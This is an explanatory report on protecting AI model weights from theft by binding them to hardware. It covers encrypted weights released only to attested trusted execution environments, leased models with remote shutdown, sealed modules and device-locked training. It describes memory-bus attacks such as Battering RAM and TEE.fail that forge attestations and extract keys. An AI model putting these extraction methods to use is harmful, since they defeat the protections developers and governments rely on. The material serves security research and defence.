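# Hardware-bound AI models: weights in silicon, encrypted weights and device locks, and what they mean for security and non-proliferation

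## Why model weights are easy to copy, and four ways to tie them to hardware

A hardware-bound model is an AI model that runs only on particular hardware. A trained model is normally a file of numbers that any computer with enough memory and processing power can run, so whoever copies the file has the model. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and their developers want to protect them from theft. Governments worry about dangerous capabilities spreading to rivals and criminals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for governing AI at the hardware layer because hardware, unlike a file, is a physical object that inspectors can check.

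### Weights, inference and copying

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A developer trains the model by adjusting its weights little by little until it predicts a very large body of text well. The other part of a model is its architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that uses the weights.

Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. The software cuts the user's text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, $x$. It multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, $W$, passes the result through a simple fixed function, and repeats this through dozens of layers, each with its own matrices. Some layers also mix in information from earlier tokens. The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one with a high score, appends it to the text, and starts over for the next token.

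The weights don't change while the model runs, so an engineer can consider putting them in read-only memory. But the chip reads them constantly. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, producing one token for a single user means moving the whole file from memory to the arithmetic units. The energy and time per token depend on how far the weights have to travel. *Ankhdjet* (2026), which presents an open-source compiler for building weights into chips, starts from this problem. Interest in building weights into silicon therefore comes partly from saving energy and time, apart from any security benefit.

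A copy of the file is as good as the original because it contains the same bits, and any machine can use it to compute the same $Wx$, apart from rounding. A thief needs little else. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists two other requirements: computing power for inference, and the architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at under $0.005 per thousand tokens and cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. At those prices, a thief could generate about 15 trillion tokens before running the stolen model cost as much as training it. Both figures are old, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion hardly depends on their exact values.

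Computer chips are harder to copy than model weights. A rival who buys a processor cannot cheaply make another one, because much of its value lies in the manufacturing process. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) compare language models with classical computers in their survey, *Model-Native Computing Architecture*. They write that the analogy between the chip and AI industries fails here because anyone can duplicate weights at almost no cost.

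Someone who holds a copy of the weights can also change them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a thief can undo this by training the weights further. A customer who can only reach the model through the developer's servers can't freely do so. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) ranked the loss of these safeguards as much more serious than the loss of the intellectual property.

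RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be true if a leak by someone who already had the file does not count as theft. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

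The size of the file is easy to work out:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{\text{number of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Developers often round the weights to 4 bits each for inference, which lowers quality somewhat. At that size, a model with 8 billion weights takes up $8 \times 10^9 \times 4 / 8 = 4 \times 10^9$ bytes, or 4 GB, which fits on a phone. A model with 1 trillion weights takes up 500 GB, which fits on a portable drive. Real files are slightly larger because they also hold some scaling factors. (At 16 bits per weight, the two models take up 16 GB and 2 TB.) Sending the 500 GB file over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over an hour.

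RAND thought these sizes could help defenders, since a very large transfer is easier to notice or block. If the hardware around a server let out only one megabit per second, the same 500 GB would take 46 days. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. The answer probably depends on the service, since a server that answers thousands of people at once needs a fair amount of outgoing bandwidth. The limit also works only in a building that the developer controls, so it can't protect a model on a customer's laptop, where, as *Amulet* (2025) notes, the weights often sit on the disk unencrypted.

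### Four designs

*Encrypting the weights to verified hardware.* The developer ships the weights encrypted. The receiving processor has a trusted execution environment (TEE), which keeps code and data isolated even from the machine's owner. The processor sends the developer's server an attestation, a signed statement of its hardware and the software it is running. If the statement passes the server's checks, the server releases the key, and the processor decrypts the weights only inside the TEE. A copy of the file from the disk is unreadable without the key. Once decrypted, though, the weights are ordinary, and anyone who gets them out of the TEE can run them anywhere.

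*Making the model depend on a device.* The developer alters the model so that it computes correctly only when combined with some property of the device. That property could come from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations yield a different secret on each chip. The developer might, for example, shuffle the rows of the weight matrices in an order derived from that secret. The shuffling cancels out on the right chip, but on any other machine the copied file loads normally and produces useless output.

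*Building the weights into the chip.* In a mask ROM, the chip's physical pattern fixes every stored bit at manufacture. A chip that holds its weights this way has no weight file to copy, but its main weights can't be updated. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) defines the general idea as a device that performs a single computation, with both architecture and weights hard-wired. The company Taalas has built Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into a chip, although Meta had already published that model's weights, so they were not secret. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip whose circuits follow one architecture but which loads its weights like any other processor. This design gains some of the efficiency of a fully hard-wired chip, but it doesn't tie the weights to the hardware because they are still stored as a file.

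*Sealing the model in a module.* A secure weight module (SWM) is a proposed tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and runs the model without ever releasing them. The version in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) has no operating system or general-purpose instruction set, only fixed-function hardware behind a defined interface. The precedent is the hardware security module, which banks and certificate authorities use to sign messages with a key that never leaves the device. In 2024, RAND recommended developing a device of this kind for AI.

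Lin and colleagues arrange three of these designs along what they call a physicalization spectrum, from encryption in a TEE, to computation that depends on a PUF, to weights burned into silicon. Each step gives up some flexibility in exchange for protection of intellectual property. The spectrum seems right as a description of how closely model and hardware have merged, but it is doubtful as a ranking of security, and the survey offers no experiments to support it as one. It omits the sealed module, which is hard to place on a single line because it could in principle accept new weights and still guard them closely. The spectrum also doesn't describe the attacker, which matters because a burglar who steals a chip with the model burned into it, the design at the far end, has a working model.

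### Three properties

The burglar shows that "protecting the weights" covers several things, which a design can provide separately:

1. *Secrecy*: nobody can read the weights out of the device.
2. *Binding*: a stolen copy does not run on other hardware.
3. *Access control*: an unauthorised person who holds the device cannot use the model.

A chip with unreadable weights and no password has secrecy without access control. A laptop that requires a password but stores the weights unencrypted on its disk has access control against a casual user, but no secrecy or binding. A model that depends on a PUF can have binding without secrecy, because an attacker can read every bit of the altered file without getting a working model. For a hardwired chip, binding depends entirely on secrecy, because anyone who recovers the weights from the silicon can run them on any graphics processor.

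The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) already draws part of this distinction. It lists "model stealing" and "unauthorized access" as separate attacks, and some of the defences in its table address both while others address only stealing.

A failure of secrecy can also do more damage than a failure of access control. A thief who defeats access control has one device and only the output it can produce. But if secrecy fails and the weights are ordinary ones, the thief can extract them once, make any number of copies and remove the safeguards.

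Binding comes in degrees, because an attacker may be able to repair a copy that does not work. *LoREnc* (2026) presents a scheme that encrypts part of a model's weights, and reports tests against attackers who try to restore the model with a limited amount of further training. It claims only practical resistance to such attempts, not the mathematical guarantee expected of cryptography. A binding method is therefore best judged by how much it costs to make a stolen copy work, compared with training a similar model from scratch.

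None of the three properties prevents distillation, in which someone trains another model to imitate the first from its outputs.

### Attackers, and RAND's scale

Whether a design has any of these properties depends on who is trying to defeat it. Five kinds of adversary matter here.

An *outside attacker* comes in over the network and starts with no legitimate access, while an *insider* already has access to the building and its systems. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Hardware binding offers only limited protection against them, because all four designs protect the model only once it enters the special hardware, and the weights still exist as an ordinary file on the machines that trained it.

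The *customer who owns the machine* has physical possession of the device and unlimited time. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) assumes this attacker controls the whole device, records everything that passes outside the TEE, and combines the recordings with the public model from which the developer started. But it excludes side-channel attacks on the TEE, which use information leaked through timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a system for phones and similar devices, excludes side channels too. It also excludes physical attacks on memory, because Arm's TrustZone, the TEE it builds on, does not encrypt memory. *LoREnc* also excludes physical side channels. Much of this work therefore assumes that the owner won't physically probe the hardware, which may be reasonable for a phone app but gives little assurance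 for a frontier model.

The *chip's manufacturer* is easy to overlook. Attestation depends on secrets that someone placed in the processor, and a factory that builds weights into a chip has to receive them in some form as part of the layout. A *state* can act as any of the others, because it can hack, recruit an employee, buy the device through a front company or pressure a manufacturer. It may also be the state where the developer has its offices. RAND thought this would make the weights significantly harder to protect if that state's intelligence services routinely operate on their own soil.

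Most discussions of weight security now use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. It defines five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for instance, can likely thwart an OC3 operation.

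| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
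| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework from weights to research ideas. It renamed the original levels WSL1 through WSL5, with W for weights, but kept their definitions.

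SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels. Those describe systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In mid-2024, RAND itself thought SL5 was not yet possible. Hardware first appears in RAND's benchmarks at SL4, which includes confidential computing, the use of TEEs to protect weights while a model runs. SL5 adds a recommendation for a device like a hardware security module. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She stressed that this was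 her own estimate, since nobody publishes the information.

The scale is a poor fit for one of the five adversaries, the customer. It grades attackers by people, time and money, and the outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 are defined as having no prior access to the organisation. A customer with $1,000 and simple tools belongs in OC1 by budget, but has physical access to the hardware from the first day, while a far richer outsider would have to break in to get it.

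## Encrypted weights that only verified hardware can open

Encrypting a file of weights is easy, and a thief is very unlikely to break a modern cipher, but an ordinary model can't run on encrypted weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that inference needs direct access to the value of every weight. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would remove this need, but it is not yet practical at the scale of AI inference. Some machine therefore has to receive the key, and the developer must choose that machine well and stop it from leaking the decrypted weights.

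A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key and puts that key on a key server. The encrypted file can now sit on ordinary storage.
2. The customer's machine starts up and measures its software. To measure a program is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The hardware signs the measurements with a private key stored in it. The resulting attestation also contains a fresh public key whose private half exists only in protected memory.
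4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the fresh public key and sends it back.
5. The protected program recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model.

The customer's own software carries the messages between the protected program and the key server. Without the fresh public key in step 3, that software could copy the server's reply and take the decryption key.

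### How a TPM ties a key to software

The oldest widely used hardware for steps 2 and 3 is the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip or a part of the processor that does the same job. A TPM contains registers that software can add to but can't set directly. The register starts at a fixed value, usually all zeros, when the machine starts. For each program that loads, the TPM then computes

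$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where PCR (platform configuration register) is the value in the register, $m$ is the program's measurement, $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings of bits. The final value depends on every program and on their order. Someone who loads a modified operating system gets a different value, and can't steer the register back to the approved one without breaking the hash function. Each program has to measure the next one before starting it, so the scheme relies on the very first piece of code, which the manufacturer protects from changes.

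A TPM can use this value to *seal* a key. It encrypts the key together with a required PCR value, using another key that never leaves the chip. Software can store the result on the disk. When software later requests the sealed key, the TPM returns it only if the current PCR value matches the required one. Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, works this way on many laptops. A thief who removes the disk gets only ciphertext. Starting the laptop from another operating system produces the wrong PCR value, so the TPM does not return the key.

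Sealing happens within one machine and needs no network. But any update to the measured software changes its measurement, so the owner has to seal the key again. With a key server, the developer can instead add the new measurement to the approved list.

A TPM alone doesn't protect the weights for long. The chip is far too small and slow to run a model, so after a successful check it releases the key to the main processor, which decrypts the weights into ordinary memory. The PCR value records which programs the machine loaded, but not what an administrator did afterwards or whether an attacker exploited a bug in an approved program.

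*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) shows how exposed weights are in ordinary memory. Naskar loaded three small models onto an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact computer whose processor and AI accelerator share memory, and recovered every byte of the weights with administrator rights and no software exploit. The experiment did not involve a TPM, but a TPM that had approved the operating system would not have prevented the recovery.

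A developer could respond by sealing the key to a locked-down operating system in which the owner has no administrator account. The owner would then have to exploit a bug in that system or attack the hardware. Where the TPM is a separate chip, the unsealed key may cross the circuit board unencrypted, and researchers with physical access have captured BitLocker keys there using cheap hobbyist equipment. Researchers have also extracted secrets from some TPMs built into processors by disturbing the power supply. For machines that face physical attack, Microsoft recommends requiring a PIN before the TPM releases the key. This helps protect a stolen laptop, but it can't stop the customer from extracting the key, because the customer knows the PIN.

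### Protected memory in processors

A TEE protects data in memory while a program is using it, which a TPM does not. The processor encrypts the TEE's part of memory with a key it holds and decrypts the data only as it enters the processor, so an administrator who reads that memory gets ciphertext. The hardware also switches off debugging features that could expose a running program, and it can measure the protected code and sign an attestation.

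Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which arrived in 2015, protect a single program. Two later technologies, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This lets existing software run with few changes, but it also puts more code inside the protected boundary, and a flaw in any of that code could expose the weights.

For large models, protecting the main processor isn't enough, because the heavy computation happens on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with built-in confidential computing, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an explainer by elsiejang1. NVIDIA shipped the feature in July 2023.

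Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to get the weights into such an accelerator. In one, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator, so the developer has to trust two TEEs. In the other, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the main processor passes along encrypted weights it can't read. An accelerator with no protection of its own can still work as an extension of the processor's TEE, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this arrangement "not airtight".

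The H100's protection has gaps too. The chip restricts access to its memory but does not encrypt it while running. Some messages that coordinate work between the processor and the GPU remain readable, and the timing of transfers may leak information. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between GPUs. This matters for large models, since one with a trillion 4-bit weights needs at least seven 80 GB H100s.

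In public documentation available around the start of 2026, elsiejang1 found no on-chip protection equivalent to NVIDIA's for AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic uses NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips, and a model that runs on all three is only as well protected as it is on the least secure of them. A developer could keep its most sensitive weights on NVIDIA hardware, but this gets harder as its fleet becomes more varied.

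How much these protections slow a model down depends largely on how much data crosses an encrypted connection. The weights cross from processor to GPU once, when the model loads. After that, the traffic is mostly prompts and output, which are tiny by comparison. Encryption between GPUs probably slows the model more, because GPUs that share a model exchange intermediate results for every token.

Companies already sell services built from these parts. The AI company Cohere, for example, runs inference in a confidential virtual machine with protected GPUs and has an Intel service check the attestation, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes shipping weights inside container images, the standard packages for cloud software, and keeping the weights encrypted until they reach a verified TEE.

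### The key server and the code it approves

Even with flawless hardware, the weights can leak through a poorly run key server or a bad program inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host computer, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

The program inside the TEE is a generic loader, which fetches a key, decrypts a model and runs it. It must contain no secrets, because anyone can take it apart, and it must never send the decrypted weights out. An attestation shows which program is running but can't establish that the program is safe. So the developer, the cloud provider and perhaps the customer all need to audit the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. The cleanest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source independently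 and compares the result with the published file.

An approved program may later turn out to have a flaw. If the key server still accepts its measurement, an attacker can load the old version and exploit the flaw. Developers therefore have to remove outdated programs from the approved list promptly. The server must also never release keys to a TEE running in debug mode.

Security also depends on where the key server runs. A cloud provider's key service is convenient, but somebody who takes over the developer's administrator account can rewrite the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any TEE. The cloud provider could in principle do the same. A server on the developer's own premises removes this danger, but building a secure one is hard. A third option is to run the key server inside a TEE, so the key never exists outside protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read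 RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. For especially dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

Encrypting the weights does not protect the readable file on the machines that trained the model. The developer can destroy that file after encrypting it, or do the last stages of training inside a TEE. A thief who steals an encrypted copy can still store it in case someone later steals the key or breaks the cipher.

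### Leasing a model to a customer

A key server can let a developer monitor a model and shut it down, as well as decide who may start it. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a prototype that the institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, built with the company Mithril Security. An "AI custodian" leases a model to an "AI borrower", who runs it inside Intel SGX on the borrower's own machines. The borrower can't read the weights. The custodian receives trustworthy figures on how much the borrower uses the model and can shut it down remotely with a switch that the borrower can't remove.

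The partners publicly released the code, which they built on BlindAI, an open-source tool that the security firm Quarkslab had audited. They suggested that a country such as the United States could use such a system to lease advanced models to its allies. They also conceded that the prototype wasn't necessarily ready for deployment, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors instead of GPUs and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. They gave no figure for the slowdown. The prototype mainly showed that metering and an off-switch can use the same protection as the weights. A borrower who extracts the weights can therefore run them elsewhere without the meter or the off-switch.

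NVIDIA now documents a similar arrangement for proprietary models on customers' machines in its *Trust & Threat Model*. The model provider encrypts the weights and defines the approved software. The customer controls what data goes in and where the output goes. A key-release authority checks the attestation and releases the key. The machine's operator can turn it off or cut its network connection, but shouldn't be able to read the weights, the keys or the memory in use.

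According to the same document, the design does not cover a malicious software image from the model provider, bugs in the inference program, a corrupt key-release administrator, side channels or physical attack. The last two are serious omissions for a machine in the customer's own building.

### Phones and other small devices

The problem is harder on phones, cars and cameras because they have little memory to set aside for a TEE. They may also have to start without an internet connection, so they can't rely on getting a key from a server each time.

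In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) handled the lack of a connection by burning a secret into the device's fuses, tiny circuit elements that the manufacturer or developer can set only once. Only software inside Arm's TrustZone can read the secret, which it uses to derive the key that decrypts the model. The model comes as WebAssembly, a portable program format, so developers don't have to rewrite it for TrustZone's restricted environment. Using WebAssembly added 22% overhead compared with an application that the team had ported by hand, while running an unaltered model added 6% to inference latency. The tests used small image-recognition models, so the figures may not apply to language models. The developer also can't withdraw the key from a device that never contacts a server.

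Naskar's design, Tessera, deals with the shortage of memory by decrypting the model a small piece at a time. The weights stay encrypted in the device's main memory, and a small decryption engine sits between that memory and the AI accelerator. When the accelerator fetches a piece, the engine decrypts it on the way. The readable weights exist only briefly, in memory on the accelerator's chip.

The device maker gives each device a key pair and locks the private key in fuses. To license a model, a developer uses the device's public key to encrypt the model's decryption key and a hash that identifies the approved application. The encrypted bundle opens only on that device and for that application.

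For the decryption itself, Tessera uses a standard cipher, AES, in counter mode. The engine generates a stream of pseudorandom bits $K$ and combines it with the ciphertext $C$ to recover the weights $M$:

$$M = C \oplus K, \qquad K = \text{AES}_k\!\left(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \lfloor P/64 \rfloor\right)$$

Here $k$ is the model's key, the nonce is a number specific to the model, and $P$ is the memory address, with memory divided into 64-byte blocks. The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Applying the same $K$ twice restores the original.

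Each block needs a different $K$. If two blocks shared one, an attacker could combine their ciphertexts and the secret part would cancel out:

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = (M_1 \oplus K) \oplus (M_2 \oplus K) = M_1 \oplus M_2$$

Many models contain long runs of zeros, and if $M_1$ is all zeros, the attacker can read $M_2$ directly. Including the address in the formula prevents this. But as the formula stands, the developer has to encrypt the weights for the exact physical addresses where the device will later load them, which is difficult in practice because operating systems usually choose those addresses freely.

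The stream $K$ depends on the address and not on the data, so the engine can compute it while waiting for memory. Naskar measured both delays on three machines. On an Intel laptop processor, computing the stream for one block took 4.2 nanoseconds and fetching the block took 71.6. On each of two Jetson computers, the stream was ready about 26 nanoseconds before the data. From these figures Naskar projects a loss of only 1.6% of memory bandwidth. Encrypting memory in pages of 4,096 bytes wastes much more, because a device that needs only 128 bytes has to fetch the whole page, which is 32 times as much data.

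Nobody has built the chip, though, so the 1.6% is an estimate. The measurements used AES running in software as a stand-in for the engine, and they show only that the stream for a single block is ready in time. In a steady flow at the projected 22.1 GB per second, a new block arrives about every 2.9 nanoseconds, so the engine would have to work on several blocks at once. Tessera's design assumes an engine that can do this, which is a familiar kind of circuit. The projection seems plausible as an upper limit on performance, which is how Naskar presents it.

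An anonymous technical disclosure, *Securing Machine Learning Models During Edge Inference* (2026), describes a similar idea for larger machines. A purpose-built accelerator decrypts the model using secrets inside the chip, and users can exchange keys with it directly. The developer then has to trust only the accelerator and its built-in software, not the host computer. The disclosure's abstract gives no measurements.

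### Attacks on the connection to memory

In the best-known recent attacks on server TEEs, researchers interfered with the connection between the processor and its memory chips without breaking the cipher.

*BadRAM* (2024) exploited the small chip that reports a memory module's size when the computer starts. The University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* explains that the researchers made modules report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same place in memory. This let the researchers bypass the protections of AMD's SEV with equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker would normally need physical access to the machine, but AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* adds that full control of the operating system could be enough if the memory module doesn't meet the standard. AMD rated the flaw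 as medium severity and issued firmware updates that check the memory at startup. Intel's SGX held up better, preventing the researchers from replaying or corrupting encrypted data, though they could still see patterns in what a program wrote, SecurityWeek reported.

*Battering RAM* (2025) bypassed the fixes. A team from KU Leuven and Birmingham placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and memory. The board cost less than €50, and the attacker needs only brief access to the motherboard, which a maintenance worker might have. On Intel machines, the researchers could read and write memory protected by SGX. On AMD machines, according to Keysight (2025), they got the hardware to attest that a backdoored virtual machine was genuine.

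*WireTap* (2025), from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used an interposer that only observed the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost up to about $1,000, and the attack could recover SGX's attestation keys.

Watching encrypted traffic is useful because these processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer who knows some of the data can build a dictionary matching ciphertext to data and use it to look up the rest. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues trace this weakness to a trade-off between encryption strength and memory size. The earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 MB, and Intel switched to deterministic encryption to reach 1 TB on servers. Even the 4 GB model from the previous section would not have fitted into the older design, so the change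 that made TEEs large enough for language models also made these attacks possible.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) extended WireTap to newer servers with DDR5 memory. The attack needs physical access and control of the operating system. Earlier work had priced the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attack takes three minutes once everything is in place, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). On a fully updated Intel machine, the team extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestations, and could then sign false attestations for SGX and TDX on any computer. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

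The team also defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing without touching the GPU's memory. They presented a genuine attestation from another computer's GPU as their own and passed the check while running the work unprotected. They demonstrated this with a notebook tool and a chat interface rather than a developer's secret weights, but a key server that relied on the same evidence would send the weights' key to an unprotected machine. An accelerator that decrypts the weights itself should resist this attack better, because the server could encrypt the key so that only the accelerator that produced the attestation can decrypt it.

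At least one attack has targeted the model itself. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, HyperTheft (2024) extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

Intel and AMD responded similarly to the three interposer attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It pointed to an integrity-checking mode on newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the position for DDR5 systems. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that the company planned no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin that credits several of the Battering RAM researchers, took the same position. Intel also told Chuang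 and colleagues that it can't replace the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so the weakness will remain as long as those servers are in use.

The companies have a point, since they had published these limits before the attacks appeared. Someone who bought a TEE to keep out a cloud provider's remote administrators still gets most of the promised protection. The limits are a bigger problem for weight security. RAND's SL4 requires a TEE that protects against physical attacks, and RAND observed in 2024 that GPUs did not offer one. NVIDIA's documentation still lists such attacks as out of scope. A developer who wants to reach SL4 with this hardware has to add physical protection by other means, such as guards and locked rooms.

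### When the customer owns the machine

Guards and locked rooms can protect the hardware when the developer or a trusted cloud provider runs the building. Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, some services that rely on TEEs began to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only particular processors in secure locations. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify the machines they control, so that others can judge how well those owners protect them.

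These checks do not protect against a customer who wants to extract the weights, because the machine may be where it should be while the customer has physical access to it. The customer also administers the operating system, which meets the other requirement of TEE.fail, and can practise on an identical server first.

The parts cost a thousand dollars, but TEE.fail also took the work of six specialists. Repeating a published attack is much easier than inventing one, though, and neither the parts nor the labour is a serious obstacle for a company or government that wants a frontier model.

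An attacker with a stolen attestation key can also make other computers pass as genuine, and so obtain keys for models that were never on the original machine. A key server can stop accepting the stolen key, but only after somebody notices the theft, and KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. Withdrawing keys also doesn't protect weights that have already leaked.

Encrypted weights are well protected on a stolen disk or in transit across a network, and reasonably well protected against a dishonest administrator who can't enter the server room. Encryption can also discourage a customer who has a contract and a reputation to lose. Current products offer little assurance against a hostile owner with the skill to open the case, and their makers don't claim otherwise.

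### Who holds the root keys

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it, and that key usually comes from a manufacturer. Chuang and colleagues found that SGX and TDX both depend on a single program, signed by Intel, to certify their attestation keys. A developer who checks an attestation from such a machine is trusting Intel that the key belongs to a genuine processor. If Intel certified a key for a machine with no protection, whether by mistake or under government pressure, the key server could not detect it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list theft of a signing key and tampering at the vendor among the risks that come with the components, however carefully a developer builds the rest of the system.

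In other designs, different parties hold the root key. In Tessera, the device maker creates each device's key pair and could keep a copy of the private key, which would open every model licensed to that device. In the TrustZone system of Vandenberghe and colleagues, the model's distributor burns the secret into each device, so the chipmaker never needs to hold it. But the distributor must prepare every device before the customer gets it, and still has to rely on the chip to protect the secret.

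Whoever controls the release of keys can stop a model from starting on any machine that needs them. A developer would see this as a safeguard, but an allied government that had built public services on a leased model might worry that the key holder could use it to pressure them.

Experts nevertheless want more of this technology. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, nine months after TEE.fail, drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities, behind a national deterrence strategy, information sharing and permission rules for AI agents. The secure weight module came eighth. Several of the agenda's writers work at Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, but the ranking came from the experts they consulted. Confidential computing was not among the six areas those experts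 judged most cost-effective, which were mostly guidance and procedures, such as a shared library of security advice and incident response plans.

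## Models altered or trained to work only on certain devices

A developer can also alter the model itself so that a stolen file does not work properly on the wrong machine. The encrypted models in the previous section need a TEE or similar protection inside the chip, and most also need a key server. An altered model may need neither, which makes this approach attractive for cheap or older hardware. It could also be a second barrier if someone gets past the encryption.

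*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of lock. A soft lock makes the model slower or less accurate on unauthorised hardware, while a hard lock makes it useless there. Suggested uses include tying a diagnostic model to a particular MRI machine and letting a carmaker distribute new driving models with less fear of copying. The paper assumes an attacker who has the locked model and knows its architecture but does not have the authorised hardware.

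### Soft locks

AI chips support different ways of running models more efficiently. Five of the ten accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared can speed up sparse models, in which many of the weights are zero. Only two support 4-bit integers. A model that works in only one of these forms runs efficiently on some chips and inefficiently on others.

To make a model sparse, engineers prune it by setting its smallest weights to zero. An ordinary network tolerates this well. ResNet50, an image-recognition network, lost only one percentage point of accuracy on pictures from 100 classes when the team pruned a quarter of its weights. The lock removes this tolerance with a short round of extra training that minimises

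$$L(f(x,p_1),\,y) + \lambda\,\bigl(\varepsilon - L(f(x,p_2),\,y)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(x,p)$ is the model's output for input $x$ after pruning a fraction $p$ of the weights, $y is the right answer, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The permitted sparsity is $p_1$ and the forbidden one is $p_2$. Training lowers the loss at $p_1$, while the squared term pulls the loss at $p_2$ towards a chosen bad value, $\varepsilon$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between these aims.

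The team used $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 5$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a loss of 5 means the model gives the right answer a probability of about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. Random guessing among ten classes gives it 10%, so the forbidden version has to confidently reject the right answer. Because the target is finite, training doesn't keep making the forbidden version worse and harming the permitted version in the process.

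The lock worked well on small models. ResNet50 kept its 78% accuracy on the 100 classes at the permitted setting and fell to about 1%, the level of random guessing, when 25% of the weights were zero. BERT, an older language model, fell from 93% to 50% on a test with two possible answers. Making the model fail when only 5% of the weights were zero was harder, and lowered ResNet50's accuracy by nine percentage points even in permitted use. Each lock took about one GPU-hour to train.

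Clifford and colleagues also tried to make models work in only one number format. On a ten-class test, a ResNet50 scored 91% in one 16-bit format but 10%, about what guessing would score, in 8-bit integers. The method failed when both formats had 8 bits. Accuracy fell to about 50% in the permitted format and was only slightly lower in the forbidden one. The team simulated these formats in software instead of testing chips that use them.

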